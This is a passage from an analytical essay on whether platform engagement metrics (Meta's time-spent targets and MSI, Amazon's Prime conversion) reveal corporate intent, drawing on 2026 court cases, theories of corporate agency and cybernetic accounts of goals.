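The two explanations of MSI, a bad measure or a different aim, apply to other metrics too. The drift hypothesis is that leaders had some other goal, such as value to users, and tuning to the metric moved the platform away from that goal. The intent hypothesis is that the metric measured what leaders wanted, and they stated a different purpose in public for the sake of appearance.

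A written target is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Executives who sincerely want to serve users still have to give teams a number, so they might write the same email asking for more time spent as executives who only want the time. Leaders reveal more by how they respond when the metric conflicts with the stated purpose. If they used time spent as a proxy for value, news that many users can't stop scrolling means the proxy is failing. They should want to hear more, and they should accept some drop in time spent to fix it. If they simply wanted time spent, they would treat the same news mainly as a public relations problem. As with MSI, the best evidence would be a change that clearly helped users but lowered the metric, along with a record of who decided what to do with it and why.

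### Targets for time

In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg testified before a Los Angeles jury in a suit brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyer produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg gave his goal for 2016 as a 12% increase in users' time spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*. That August, lawyers for four states showed a court in Oakland a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, as The Next Web reported in *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more tentative in a deposition, saying that Zuckerberg "is suggesting" teen time spent as the top goal for 2017. He is quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts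 that are also suing Meta.

In a deposition that New Mexico jurors watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017, as Lee reported in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (2026). The date is plausible, because the News Feed team adopted MSI that November. But MSI also counted engagement, so the company still had engagement targets after it stopped setting targets for time spent. A Meta research presentation from June 2023 described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

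Lanier also showed jurors more recent "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). That is a 15% rise over three years, or about 5% a year, much slower than the 12% Zuckerberg had sought for 2016 alone. Lanier contrasted these documents with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent on the app. Zuckerberg denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling and called time a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

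Whatever managers call a milestone, it works as a target rather than a forecast if they move engineers or cut bonuses when a team misses it. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement, including time spent. The testimony quoted in the districts' brief gives no dates for those bonuses, so it doesn't show whether the practice continued after 2017.

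Zuckerberg explained the proxy with a "basic assumption" that people will do something more if it is valuable to them. When Lanier asked whether people also do something more if they are addicted to it, Zuckerberg replied, "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here." Kleinberg and colleagues showed how moreishness can lengthen sessions as much as value does. Still, Zuckerberg could have sincerely held his assumption, which is all the drift hypothesis requires.

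His testimony about money is similarly inconclusive. He said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue and that he does not care about the next quarter. Internal documents in the districts' brief put the lifetime value of a user who joins Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for older teenagers, because those who join youngest stay longest. A 2018 document estimated the present value of the company's losses among teenagers at about $12 billion. Teenagers who bring in little revenue this year can still be worth a great deal over thirty years. An executive thinking that far ahead may therefore want to serve them well or just want to keep them, and in either case would pay close attention to how much time they spend.

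### Aiming, foreseeing and not finding out

Someone aims at an effect if they want it for itself or as a means to something else. They merely foresee an effect if they expect it but their plan doesn't depend on it. A dentist who drills a tooth aims at a sound tooth and foresees pain. The plan works just as well if an anaesthetic removes the pain. Someone may also suspect an effect and avoid finding out. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that people who aim at an effect also track whether it occurs and try something else if it doesn't.

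By Bratman's test, Meta's leaders aimed to get teenagers to use its apps. They tracked teenagers' use closely, and when it fell they tried something else. After TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and slowed Meta's growth among American teenagers, the company rushed out Reels, its own feed of short videos. Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone at Meta would have tried something else if teenagers had used Instagram for just as long and slept well. The leaders at most foresaw lost sleep and depression, without aiming at them.

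Compulsion is a harder case because it could be a means of keeping people on the app. If endless scrolling works by weakening their self-control, an executive who wants the extra time may seem to want the weakened control too. A senior research leader at Instagram described the product in roughly those terms around the end of 2019, writing that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement". The researcher was arguing that users should be warned, not describing the executives' plan. A manager who approves endless scrolling because it performed well in an A/B test may have no view about why it works, and would be just as pleased if the extra time came from better videos.

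There is good evidence that the leaders foresaw some compulsive use. In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and compared their answers with their behaviour over the previous month. They defined "problematic use" as use that came with guilt or a lack of control and interfered with things like sleep or relationships. They reported to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, that 3.1% of the users had severe problematic use and 55% had a mild form. Zuckerberg accepted in his deposition that 3% of billions of people is millions. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%, but the researchers had changed the questions, so the two figures do not show that the problem quadrupled.

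Executives could know that some users had lost control without knowing that the design caused it. On the question of cause, the New Mexico court heard about an internal report from as early as 2018 that described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". Zuckerberg still maintains that research has not shown that social media worsens mental health.

Two incidents from 2017 look more like executives declining to learn. A data science intern surveyed 1,300 Facebook users, built a model and estimated that there were nearly 200,000 people "we could call addicted." The intern asked to discuss the findings with Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time. Mosseri did not take up the request, and later testified that he can't meet every intern who contacts him. That November, Sean Parker, an early president of Facebook, said publicly that its builders had set out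 to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Zuckerberg saw the headlines but did not contact Parker, and said in his deposition that he didn't "need to investigate that."

Each man may have had an innocent reason, since executives are busy and Parker had left long before. Within a year, the company had also surveyed 20,000 people on the subject and told Zuckerberg the answer, which is evidence against a policy of staying ignorant. The documents are stronger evidence that leaders learned of a problem and did too little about it than that they avoided learning of it. Meta's lawyers reply that the company introduced time-management tools in 2018 and special accounts for teenagers in 2024.

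Leaders can also accept a harm by demanding strong proof before acting on it. Meta had temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery. Lanier said that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). Zuckerberg lifted the ban, though Instagram would not recommend the filters. He testified that he had a "high bar" for restricting how people express themselves and had seen no clear evidence of harm. New features apparently needed less proof. According to an internal slide quoted in the districts' brief, 17 of more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021 led to "integrity regressions", meaning setbacks in safety. If a company needs strong proof to remove a feature and much less to add one, it will accumulate harms that nobody intended.

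### What the courts decided

Two juries found against Meta within two days, and neither had to decide whether the company set out to addict or injure children.

| Decision in 2026 | Main finding | State of mind it required |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, 24 March | Meta misled people and took unfair advantage of children's inexperience | Knowing violation of consumer law |
| Los Angeles jury on liability, 25 March | Meta was negligent and failed to warn users | For the warnings, that Meta knew or should have known of the danger |
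| Los Angeles jury on punitive damages, 25 March | Meta acted with malice, oppression or fraud | Conscious disregard of others' rights or safety was enough |
| New Mexico judge, 6 August | Meta's platforms contributed to a public nuisance | Knowledge for one form of nuisance, none for the other |

In the New Mexico case, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices, as Lee reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Under the judge's instructions, a violation was a person under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they weren't properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The count therefore estimates how many young people Meta misled, not how many it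 harmed. The verdict supports one part of the intent hypothesis, that the public account was misleading, but it doesn't show that Meta intended the harms, because a company might also hide harms it didn't intend.

The Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, for the rest. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta knew or should reasonably have known of the danger to minors. The second half of that question could cover an executive who honestly failed to notice the danger, so the finding of liability is compatible with drift.

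The jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it against Meta. To do so, it had to find that Kaley had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence. The jurors ticked yes on a second *Verdict Form*, which did not require them to specify which of the three they meant. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, malice can be either conduct intended to injure or "despicable" conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. So the jurors may all have believed that Meta knew of the danger and carried on, without any of them believing that it wanted to hurt Kaley.

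Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley, regardless of the content Kaley saw there. She upheld the punitive damages because the evidence showed "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, according to a passage quoted by Kaley's lawyers in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2026). In the terms used above, that is foreseeing an effect and going ahead anyway. Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), so a higher court may still disagree.

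The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, came closest to ruling on what the design was for. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He treated the harm as a result of that aim. He also found that the platforms provide a valuable service to many people in the state. Arvind Narayanan testified as an expert that Meta could ask users more often what they value and measure value over the long run, instead of relying on very short experiments. Because these alternatives existed, drift is a weaker excuse, but the testimony doesn't refute Zuckerberg's claim that he took engagement as a sign of value.

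### Amazon's clearer pages

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership scheme. The metric was conversion, the share of shoppers who sign up. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their clear consent and then made it hard to leave. Joining took a click or two, while cancelling took six clicks over four pages, a process staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem. According to the FTC, Amazon tested clearer pages, saw enrolments fall, and held the changes back. The agency also alleged that leaders slowed or rejected simpler ways to cancel because these would cost the company money.

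This comes close to the ideal evidence described earlier, a change that helped users and lowered the metric. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 shoppers join Prime on the old page and 85 join on a clearer one. A team that judges pages by conversion would see a 15% drop in sign-ups. But if 12 of the missing 15 would have joined without realising it, the clearer page lost Amazon 3 willing members and saved 12 people from a charge they didn't want. A team that has seen such a result can no longer say it didn't know the metric included unwanted sign-ups.

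Amazon could answer that any extra step puts off some people who would have been glad to join, and the conversion figures alone can't rule that out. Analysts could test this by comparing how often people who joined on each page used Prime's benefits, and how many cancelled soon after the first charge. But some staff seem to have been sure of the cause. The FTC has quoted an internal comment that called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

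Amazon denied the allegations and said it made joining and cancelling clear and simple. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days after the trial opened, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. No jury therefore decided why its executives had kept the old pages. On the evidence the FTC described, the intent hypothesis fits Amazon better than it fits Meta, because Amazon had measured a direct link between the clearer page and the lost sign-ups.

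### Whose documents, and which executives?

Most of the internal documents in these cases reached the public because an opponent's lawyers chose them. Suppose a company's staff write 100 million messages in ten years, and one in a million sounds damning because the writer was joking, angry or badly informed. Lawyers will find 100 such messages whether the company's motives were good or bad. The districts' brief prominently quotes a chat in which a researcher called Instagram "a drug" and colleagues "basically pushers". The chat is evidence of what one researcher thought, and the same researcher complained that Mosseri did not want to hear it.

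Meta also selects evidence that favors it. In Oakland, both sides cited the same survey of teenagers. The states pointed to the one in five who felt worse after using the apps, and Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positive. When Meta published annotated versions of leaked research in 2021, one of the researchers complained that the company was "trying to discredit the work". Zuckerberg testified about his past motives with a great deal of money at stake.

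Facts that both sides accept, such as the early time targets, are safer to rely on, and so are figures that researchers sent to a named executive on a known date. Testimony under cross-examination is better evidence than a quotation in a brief, but there will be less of it than people expected. Meta's settlement with the states ended the Oakland trial before Zuckerberg was due to appear, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

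These safer facts support the intent hypothesis for time spent in 2016, when Zuckerberg wanted people to spend more time on the platform and told his staff so. They don't establish whether he wanted time instead of value or as a sign of value. After 2017 the case for intent depends more on how he and others responded to bad news, and that evidence is mixed.

The executives may also have disagreed with one another. Parker said that Facebook's founders understood what they were doing to people and "did it anyway", while Zuckerberg denies that the products work that way. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, wrote to Meta's chief product officer about the gap between the harm that users described and the figures the company reported. He testified that he took his concerns to the top because any change "had to come from Mark himself". Executives can approve the same target without ever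 discussing its purpose. One may want more time spent because it brings in revenue, another because it seems to show that people are happy, and a third may doubt the target but accept it.

California's Civil Code allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, oppression or fraud. On the verdict form in Kaley's case, jurors had to answer only whether "Meta" had acted that way, so they could agree about the company without agreeing on which person in it had consciously disregarded the danger.

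## Does the goal belong to the firm?

When people say that "Meta" disregarded something, they may just mean that Zuckerberg and a few colleagues did. Some philosophers take such statements literally, and hold that a company can be a group agent with goals that its executives don't all share. If they are right, a tuning loop could serve a goal of Meta's or Amazon's that no executive personally holds.

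### Decisions that count as the company's

The philosopher Peter French argued for this view in 1979. He located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure, the way it "makes decisions and converts them into actions" (quoted in Bant and Faugno, *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, 2024). The structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. Some rules concern procedure, such as a majority vote of the board. Others refer to company policy, by which French meant broad statements of what the company believes about its business and how it intends to operate.

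Suppose a company has a policy of expanding abroad, and its three directors vote to buy a foreign rival. One wants a bigger bonus, another wants to please the chair, and the third wants the meeting to end. None of them votes for the purchase in order to expand the company. On French's account, the company still buys the rival in order to expand, because the vote follows the company's rules and carries out its policy.

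A launch rule fits easily into such a structure. If the rule is to release any change that raises sessions per user, a release that follows it is the company's act, whatever the product manager hoped for. But the rule alone doesn't make more sessions the company's goal. A hospital can admit every child with a temperature above 40°C without aiming for high temperatures. On French's account, a launch metric is the company's goal if the company's policy is to raise it. Otherwise, the metric is part of the procedure staff use to judge whether a change serves some other policy.

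Critics objected that charts and written policies often bear little relation to how companies make decisions. A platform's published policy may be to connect friends, while its staff release whatever changes increase the number of comments. In that case, French's account has to use the policy that staff actually follow, which is harder to establish than the published one.

### Evidence or motive?

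Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more general account in a 2011 book. To count as an agent, a person, animal or group needs states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it by specifying how the world should be, and the capacity to act on both when they don't match. A company can meet these conditions. Its research reports represent the world, its adopted targets specify how things should be, and its staff and budget let it act.

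A launch metric can both represent the world and motivate action. When a dashboard shows that people spend 40 minutes a day on an app, the figure represents how they use it. If managers then set a target of 46 minutes and assign engineers to reach it, the target motivates the engineers' work. Even then, the company may want the minutes themselves, or it may treat them as evidence of something else, as Zuckerberg testified.

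A company's response to bad news, like an individual executive's, helps separate the two cases. If the company learns that the extra minutes came from people who couldn't stop scrolling, it has reason to stop pursuing those minutes only if it was treating time as evidence of value.

By this standard, YouTube treated clicks as evidence, or at most as a means. It abandoned them in 2012 when they stopped tracking what viewers wanted, and accepted a 20% fall in views. Facebook's treatment of MSI is less clear. According to Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg would not launch a safeguard that significantly reduced MSI, so the metric worked as a goal in that decision. Yet the company rewrote the formula several times, which makes little sense if it wanted the points for their own sake.

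Someone who walks 10,000 steps a day to stay healthy does aim at the steps, but would give them up on a doctor's advice. A company can likewise hold a metric as a goal for the sake of another goal. A team can also work toward the metric for six months while executives treat it as evidence about the product. List and Pettit's conditions show what to look for, but a company's response to one piece of bad news may not be enough to classify its metric.

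### A launch that most executives oppose

These accounts would matter little if a company's goals always matched its executives' goals. List and Pettit's main argument that the two can differ starts with three executives who agree that a change should launch only if it serves users (P) and its side effects are tolerable (Q). They then vote on a particular change.

| | P: it serves users | Q: side effects are tolerable | Launch? |
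|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each executive's views are consistent, the majority positions contradict each other. Most executives accept each condition, and most accept that a change meeting both should launch, but most reject the launch. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

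If the company votes on the two conditions and follows the results, it launches the change against the judgement of two of its three executives. If it votes only on the launch, it holds the change back but can't explain the decision by pointing to a condition that the change failed. List and Pettit proved that a voting procedure can't guarantee consistent results if it allows any consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject.

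If a third condition requires the change to be legal, and each of the three executives rejects a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three executives oppose the launch. If the company votes on each condition separately and releases whatever passes all of them, its engineers will ship a change that none of the executives wanted.

The company in this example has a plan that most or all of its executives would have voted down. It assigns people to the plan, sets a deadline and deals with obstacles. If it uses the same procedure every week, it will steadily pursue changes that its leaders would reject if they considered each one individually.

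That shows only that a company's goals can differ from its executives' goals. The executives chose the procedure and can replace it. In many companies, one executive can also overrule every vote, so the company's goals will usually stay close to that executive's. Stepanov's memo records what "Mark" thought about the safeguard, and Arturo Bejar believed that change at Meta had to come from Zuckerberg.

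### Bargains and constraints

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March held instead, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), that only individuals, not groups, have goals. They and their colleague Herbert Simon wanted to explain how people in organisations really make decisions. According to Augier's *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009), they thought neoclassical economics paid too little attention to how institutions and human thinking limit those decisions.

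Cyert and March describe a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and others, who bargain over what it will do. They win one another's agreement with money, budgets and promises about policy. The resulting commitments may conflict, and the coalition survives partly by attending to them at different times. On this view, "the company's goal" refers to the coalition's current compromise. On a platform, for example, a growth team may want more sessions while a safety team wants fewer harmful posts. The compromise shifts toward the safety team after a scandal and toward the growth team when user numbers fall.

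The blog post *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) extends the challenge to List and Pettit's third condition. It argues that people with a stake in the outcome constantly distort an organisation's beliefs, its intentions and the way it carries them out, and that the organisation has little ability to correct these distortions by rational standards. If that is right, companies are poor agents. But people are divided too, and we still credit them with goals. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, keeps scrolling after the reflective side has lost interest. The objection is strongest against companies whose research never affects decisions, and weaker against those that regularly act on what they learn.

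Simon thought that looking for a single organisational goal was a mistake. In a 1964 article, he described decisions as a search for actions that meet a set of requirements, and argued that the whole set is best regarded as the goal. Even profit may be only one of the requirements. In the summary given by TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a firm must earn at least a critical level of profit, and beyond that it gives priority to other goals.

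A choice between three tested changes shows why it can be hard to pick out one requirement as the goal.

| Change | Sessions per user | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | +4% |
| B | +1% | No change |
| C | No change | −5% |

One company maximizes sessions, provided that complaints rise by no more than 1%. Another minimizes complaints, provided that sessions rise by at least 1%. Both launch B, so an outsider who sees only the launch can't tell which company wants sessions and which wants satisfied users.

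More choices can tell the two companies apart. If a fourth change raises sessions by 2% and complaints by 1%, the first company will prefer it to B and the second won't. Simon also noted that people tend to call a requirement the "goal" when it guides the search for new options. If a company's engineers spend their days looking for ways to raise sessions and check complaints only at the end, raising sessions is more plausibly the goal than limiting complaints. Bing's engineers, for example, looked for extra revenue from new links and then cut the number of ads until engagement returned to its original level.

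### Can there be an intention without a mind?

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that companies do things, but analyses what they do as the actions of individuals. If three people lift a piano together, there is one event with three agents, and the group is not a fourth. Companies need a more complicated analysis because they have roles and rules. When a spokesperson announces a decision, the announcement counts as the company's because the company's members accept a rule that gives the spokesperson that role.

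Ludwig can describe the executives' vote in the same terms. All three intend to follow a procedure and to do their part in whatever it produces. When we say that the company intends to launch, we are talking about them and their procedure. This explains, without positing another subject, how a company can "want" what most of its executives voted against. But a list of the executives' personal wishes will give the wrong prediction of the next launch, so a forecaster has to know the procedure, which French, List and Pettit emphasise.

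Michael Bratman takes a middle position in a 2022 book, arguing that when people accept shared rules for making decisions, the resulting decisions can be intentions of the institution itself. Like a person's intentions, they settle a question, coordinate later plans and stay in place unless someone has reason to reopen the matter. But an institution can have such intentions without the dense network of beliefs, desires and feelings that makes a person a full subject.

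This view suits a company with a launch metric. Meta could intend to raise daily use to 46 minutes even if there is no fact about what Meta hopes, fears or finds interesting. To assign the goal to the firm, we need to show that its members adopted it through procedures they accept and that it guides their plans. We don't need to show that Meta has a mind. Ludwig would still say that those facts are ultimately about individuals, but that disagreement doesn't affect which goal the company pursues.

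### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

Courts have to answer this question before philosophers settle it, because many legal wrongs require a state of mind. English law has traditionally looked for a senior person who represents the company's "directing mind and will" and attributed that person's state of mind to the company. This works for a small family business, but it works badly for a large company where knowledge is spread across departments and software makes many of the decisions.

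Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes an additional method called "systems intentionality" in *Catching the corporate conscience* (Bant, 2022). A company has no natural mind or memory, so it needs systems, policies and practices to act consistently. Each system coordinates steps towards some end. Bant argues that by adopting and running a system, a company both has an intention and reveals it, just as a cook who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, even if a machine or an uninterested assistant does the mixing.

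Suppose the cook claims to follow a cake recipe but keeps producing pancakes. The first few times, this may be a mistake. If the cook repeats the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, the cook clearly means to make them. Similarly, a platform company may choose a metric that it sincerely believes stands for value to users. The example suggests that if its staff later discover what the metric really rewards and keep it anyway, the company comes to intend that result.

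Bant gives little weight to official statements that conflict with daily practice. In the Australian cases Bant draws on, evidence of a company's systems included sales scripts, staff incentives, refund terms and complaint handling. For a platform, the equivalents would be its launch rules, bonuses and default settings. Bant and Faugno compare two automatic fee systems. One company takes no fee unless the customer has clearly authorised it, while another takes fees until somebody intervenes. The second default suggests that the company puts profit above honesty, even if both companies publish the same statement of values.

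The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) considered Bant's approach for England and Wales. The Commission, which advises the government on law reform, liked that the approach covers automated decisions and excludes the acts of truly rogue employees. But it pointed out that this would be a new kind of inference for courts, which infer a person's state of mind from that person's conduct. Under Bant's approach, they would instead infer "a corporate goal", which no human being need hold. Bant replies that a court doesn't have to infer anything hidden, because the company's intention is present in the system itself.

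The Law Commission also doubted that systems could show the specific knowledge most offences require. In its example, one manager knows a customer will default on a payment. The finance director knows the firm can't survive without that payment, and the chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the firm is sound. It seems odd to say the company lied. Bant and Faugno agree, because the three people weren't taking part in a coordinated process. They would judge the company differently if it had a system that kept bad news from reaching the board. On a platform, it would similarly matter whether research on harm had a regular route to the people who approve launches.

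The Commission decided against the model as a general reform of criminal law, though it left open using it for specific offences.

### The Captain Cook College case

Australian judges have gone further. Captain Cook College offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It changed its enrolment process and removed safeguards against the known risk that people who didn't understand what they were signing, or weren't suited to the courses, would enrol and stay enrolled until the college could claim their fees. The college collected about A$54 million for such students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

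In 2024 the High Court of Australia decided the college's appeal in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that all seven judges found that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice Gordon drew on Bant's work and wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems". Not all of the judges adopted this theory. Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* notes that two others supported the relevant reasoning and that Justice Edelman developed a related approach.

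Gordon and Edelman differed on which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control a company, while Gordon allowed that a system may grow out of practice. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) argues for the broader view, because under a narrow one a company could escape liability for long-standing malpractice by claiming that its senior officers didn't know about it. The difference matters for tuning because a team can get into the habit of ignoring a safety check without any executive telling it to.

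The case concerns a consumer law and doesn't settle whether companies really have intentions. Edelman wrote that the law treats a company as though its system were a natural person, and Ludwig could accept that as a useful legal device. Still, the reasoning applies easily to a platform, because enrolment at the college worked much like conversion at Amazon. Staff removed a safeguard, and the company gained paying customers, some of whom had not knowingly chosen to pay.

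### Does every side effect become an intention?

If we infer a company's intentions from the results of its systems, we may credit it with intentions it doesn't have. Software that times an app's notifications might learn that people often open the ones sent at 2 a.m. Many users would then wake up, open the app and feel tired the next day. The company set out to get more opens, and it would be strange to say that from the first night it also intended to make people tired.

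On Bant's model, a company always intends the conduct that its system coordinates, which here is sending notifications at times when people open them. Bant says a court may find that the company also intends a result if the system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. The company can reply that the system malfunctioned. If the company merely knew of a risk and unreasonably went ahead, the right verdict may be recklessness.

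These distinctions work well for effects that nobody foresaw, but less well for effects that a company foresees and doesn't want. If the company leaves the schedule alone after users complain of tiredness, it is knowingly running a system that regularly tires them. Bant and Faugno add that leaving out a way to detect and correct an inevitable harm can be part of a system's design, and can sometimes even show an intention to cause the harm for profit. But every company leaves most of its product's possible effects unmeasured, so a missing check is strong evidence only where the harm was obvious.

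As with the dentist's drilling, we can tell whether an effect is a means or a side effect by asking whether the plan would work just as well without it. If users woke at 2 a.m., opened the app and felt fine the next day, the app would get just as many opens, so their tiredness is a side effect. If nobody woke up, the extra opens would vanish. Waking people is therefore how the schedule works, and a company that keeps the schedule after learning this has adopted waking people as a means.

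The same test applies to Amazon's sign-up pages. In the earlier illustration, the old page brought in 15 more members per 1,000 shoppers than the clearer one, but 12 of them hadn't realised they were joining. Without those 12, the old page's advantage would shrink to 3, so accidental sign-ups would be most of the reason to prefer it. A company that knew this and kept the old page could hardly call the accidental sign-ups a side effect.

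### When the goal was never coherent

All of this assumes that the metric was meant to serve some purpose. David Manheim questions that assumption in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). If a committee's members have incompatible goals, no metric can serve them all, and a compromise may leave the conflict unresolved. His example is education, where people variously want contented adults, employable workers, curious students and informed citizens. When goals are this unclear, organisations tend to measure whatever is most convenient.

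A second vote shows how deep the problem can go. Three executives each rank three purposes for a feed.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Revenue | Friendship | Informed users |
| Second executive | Friendship | Informed users | Revenue |
| Third executive | Informed users | Revenue | Friendship |

Two of the three executives prefer revenue to friendship, two prefer friendship to informed users, and two prefer informed users to revenue. Whichever purpose the company chooses, two of them would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two purposes at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. They may avoid the argument by agreeing to count comments, which each of them can connect to a favourite purpose, but this leaves the company's purpose unsettled.

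Such a metric can't drift from the company's purpose, because the company doesn't have one. Critics can still show that it departs from what a particular executive wanted or from what users want. The executives who adopted MSI may have lacked a shared purpose, with some hoping for better contact between friends and others for more posts. Manheim recommends structured discussion that aims for a result everyone can accept, even if nobody thinks it ideal. A company that holds this discussion before choosing a metric will have a clearer standard for judging when the metric has failed.

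### Owning a goal and answering for it

A firm owns the goal of its tuning loop if its members, acting in their roles, adopted that goal or knowingly let it become established practice. The goal must also guide their plans from one project to the next and remain in place after the people who first set it leave. If the firm claims that the metric is only a proxy for some other purpose, ownership depends on how the firm responds when it learns that the two conflict. The stated purpose is the firm's own if it drops or repairs the metric, even when it loses something by doing so. If it understands the conflict and could act on it but keeps the metric unchanged, its goal is what the metric rewards.

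By this standard, time spent was Facebook's goal for 2016 as well as Zuckerberg's, because he set it as chief executive and the company organised work around it. Keeping MSI high was also a goal of the firm by April 2020. It is unclear what further purpose, if any, either metric served.

A firm's responsibility for a harm doesn't depend on whether the harm was its goal. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and has control over the choice. A firm can meet those conditions for a harm it never aimed at. If it carelessly fails to notice a danger, for example, it may have to pay for the resulting injuries. A firm can also have a goal, such as more viewing, without deserving blame, if pursuing that goal harms nobody.

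A company's responsibility also doesn't cancel that of the people in it. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane argued that some corporate responsibility can't be passed on to individuals even in principle, a thesis that Garrett (1989) examines. The vote with three conditions is a plausible example, since every executive opposed the launch. But those executives chose a procedure that could override all of them, and they are responsible for keeping it once they see what it does. In the Captain Cook case, the High Court held the college liable for its system. It also held Mr Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, liable for being knowingly involved.

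## Does the loop have a goal of its own?

A number can't pursue anything, so when people say that a platform's metric "wants" more clicks, they must mean that something else is pursuing the number. It could be the ranking model or the whole tuning loop, including the people who run it. If clicks fell by half overnight, a ranking model retrained on the new data would predict fewer clicks and continue ranking as before, while the staff would drop their other work to find out why.

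Whether either candidate has a goal depends on what counts as a goal. The usual test case is a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody thinks it cares what the temperature is.

### Correcting errors

One influential answer grew out of work in the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as aiming at some final condition. They argued that such behaviour requires negative feedback, which uses signals about the remaining distance from the goal to reduce that distance. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock moves toward no final condition, and a gun serves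 whatever purpose its user has. The paper called machines such as a homing torpedo, which corrects its own course toward its target, "intrinsically purposeful".

A thermostat passes this test, but a marble in a bowl seems to pass it too, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel therefore required that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. A heater can be on or off at any temperature, whereas the marble's position determines the force on it. Nagel also looked for persistence (the system makes up for disturbances) and plasticity (it can reach the goal by different routes).

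Training a ranking model uses feedback to reduce the error in its predictions, so on this account daily retraining aims at accurate prediction rather than at clicks. Clicks matter only when the software sorts posts by their scores, and the software never checks whether enough clicks followed.

The whole loop does check its results against a goal. If managers treat a figure such as Meta's 46 minutes a day as a target and add engineers when use falls short, the loop corrects its error much like a thermostat. It also has many more ways to reach its goal than a thermostat does. If phone makers made notifications easier to block, a team could turn to emails or better videos. The account fits less well if there is no target and staff release whatever raises the number, because then no result would lead them to stop.

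### Predicting behaviour

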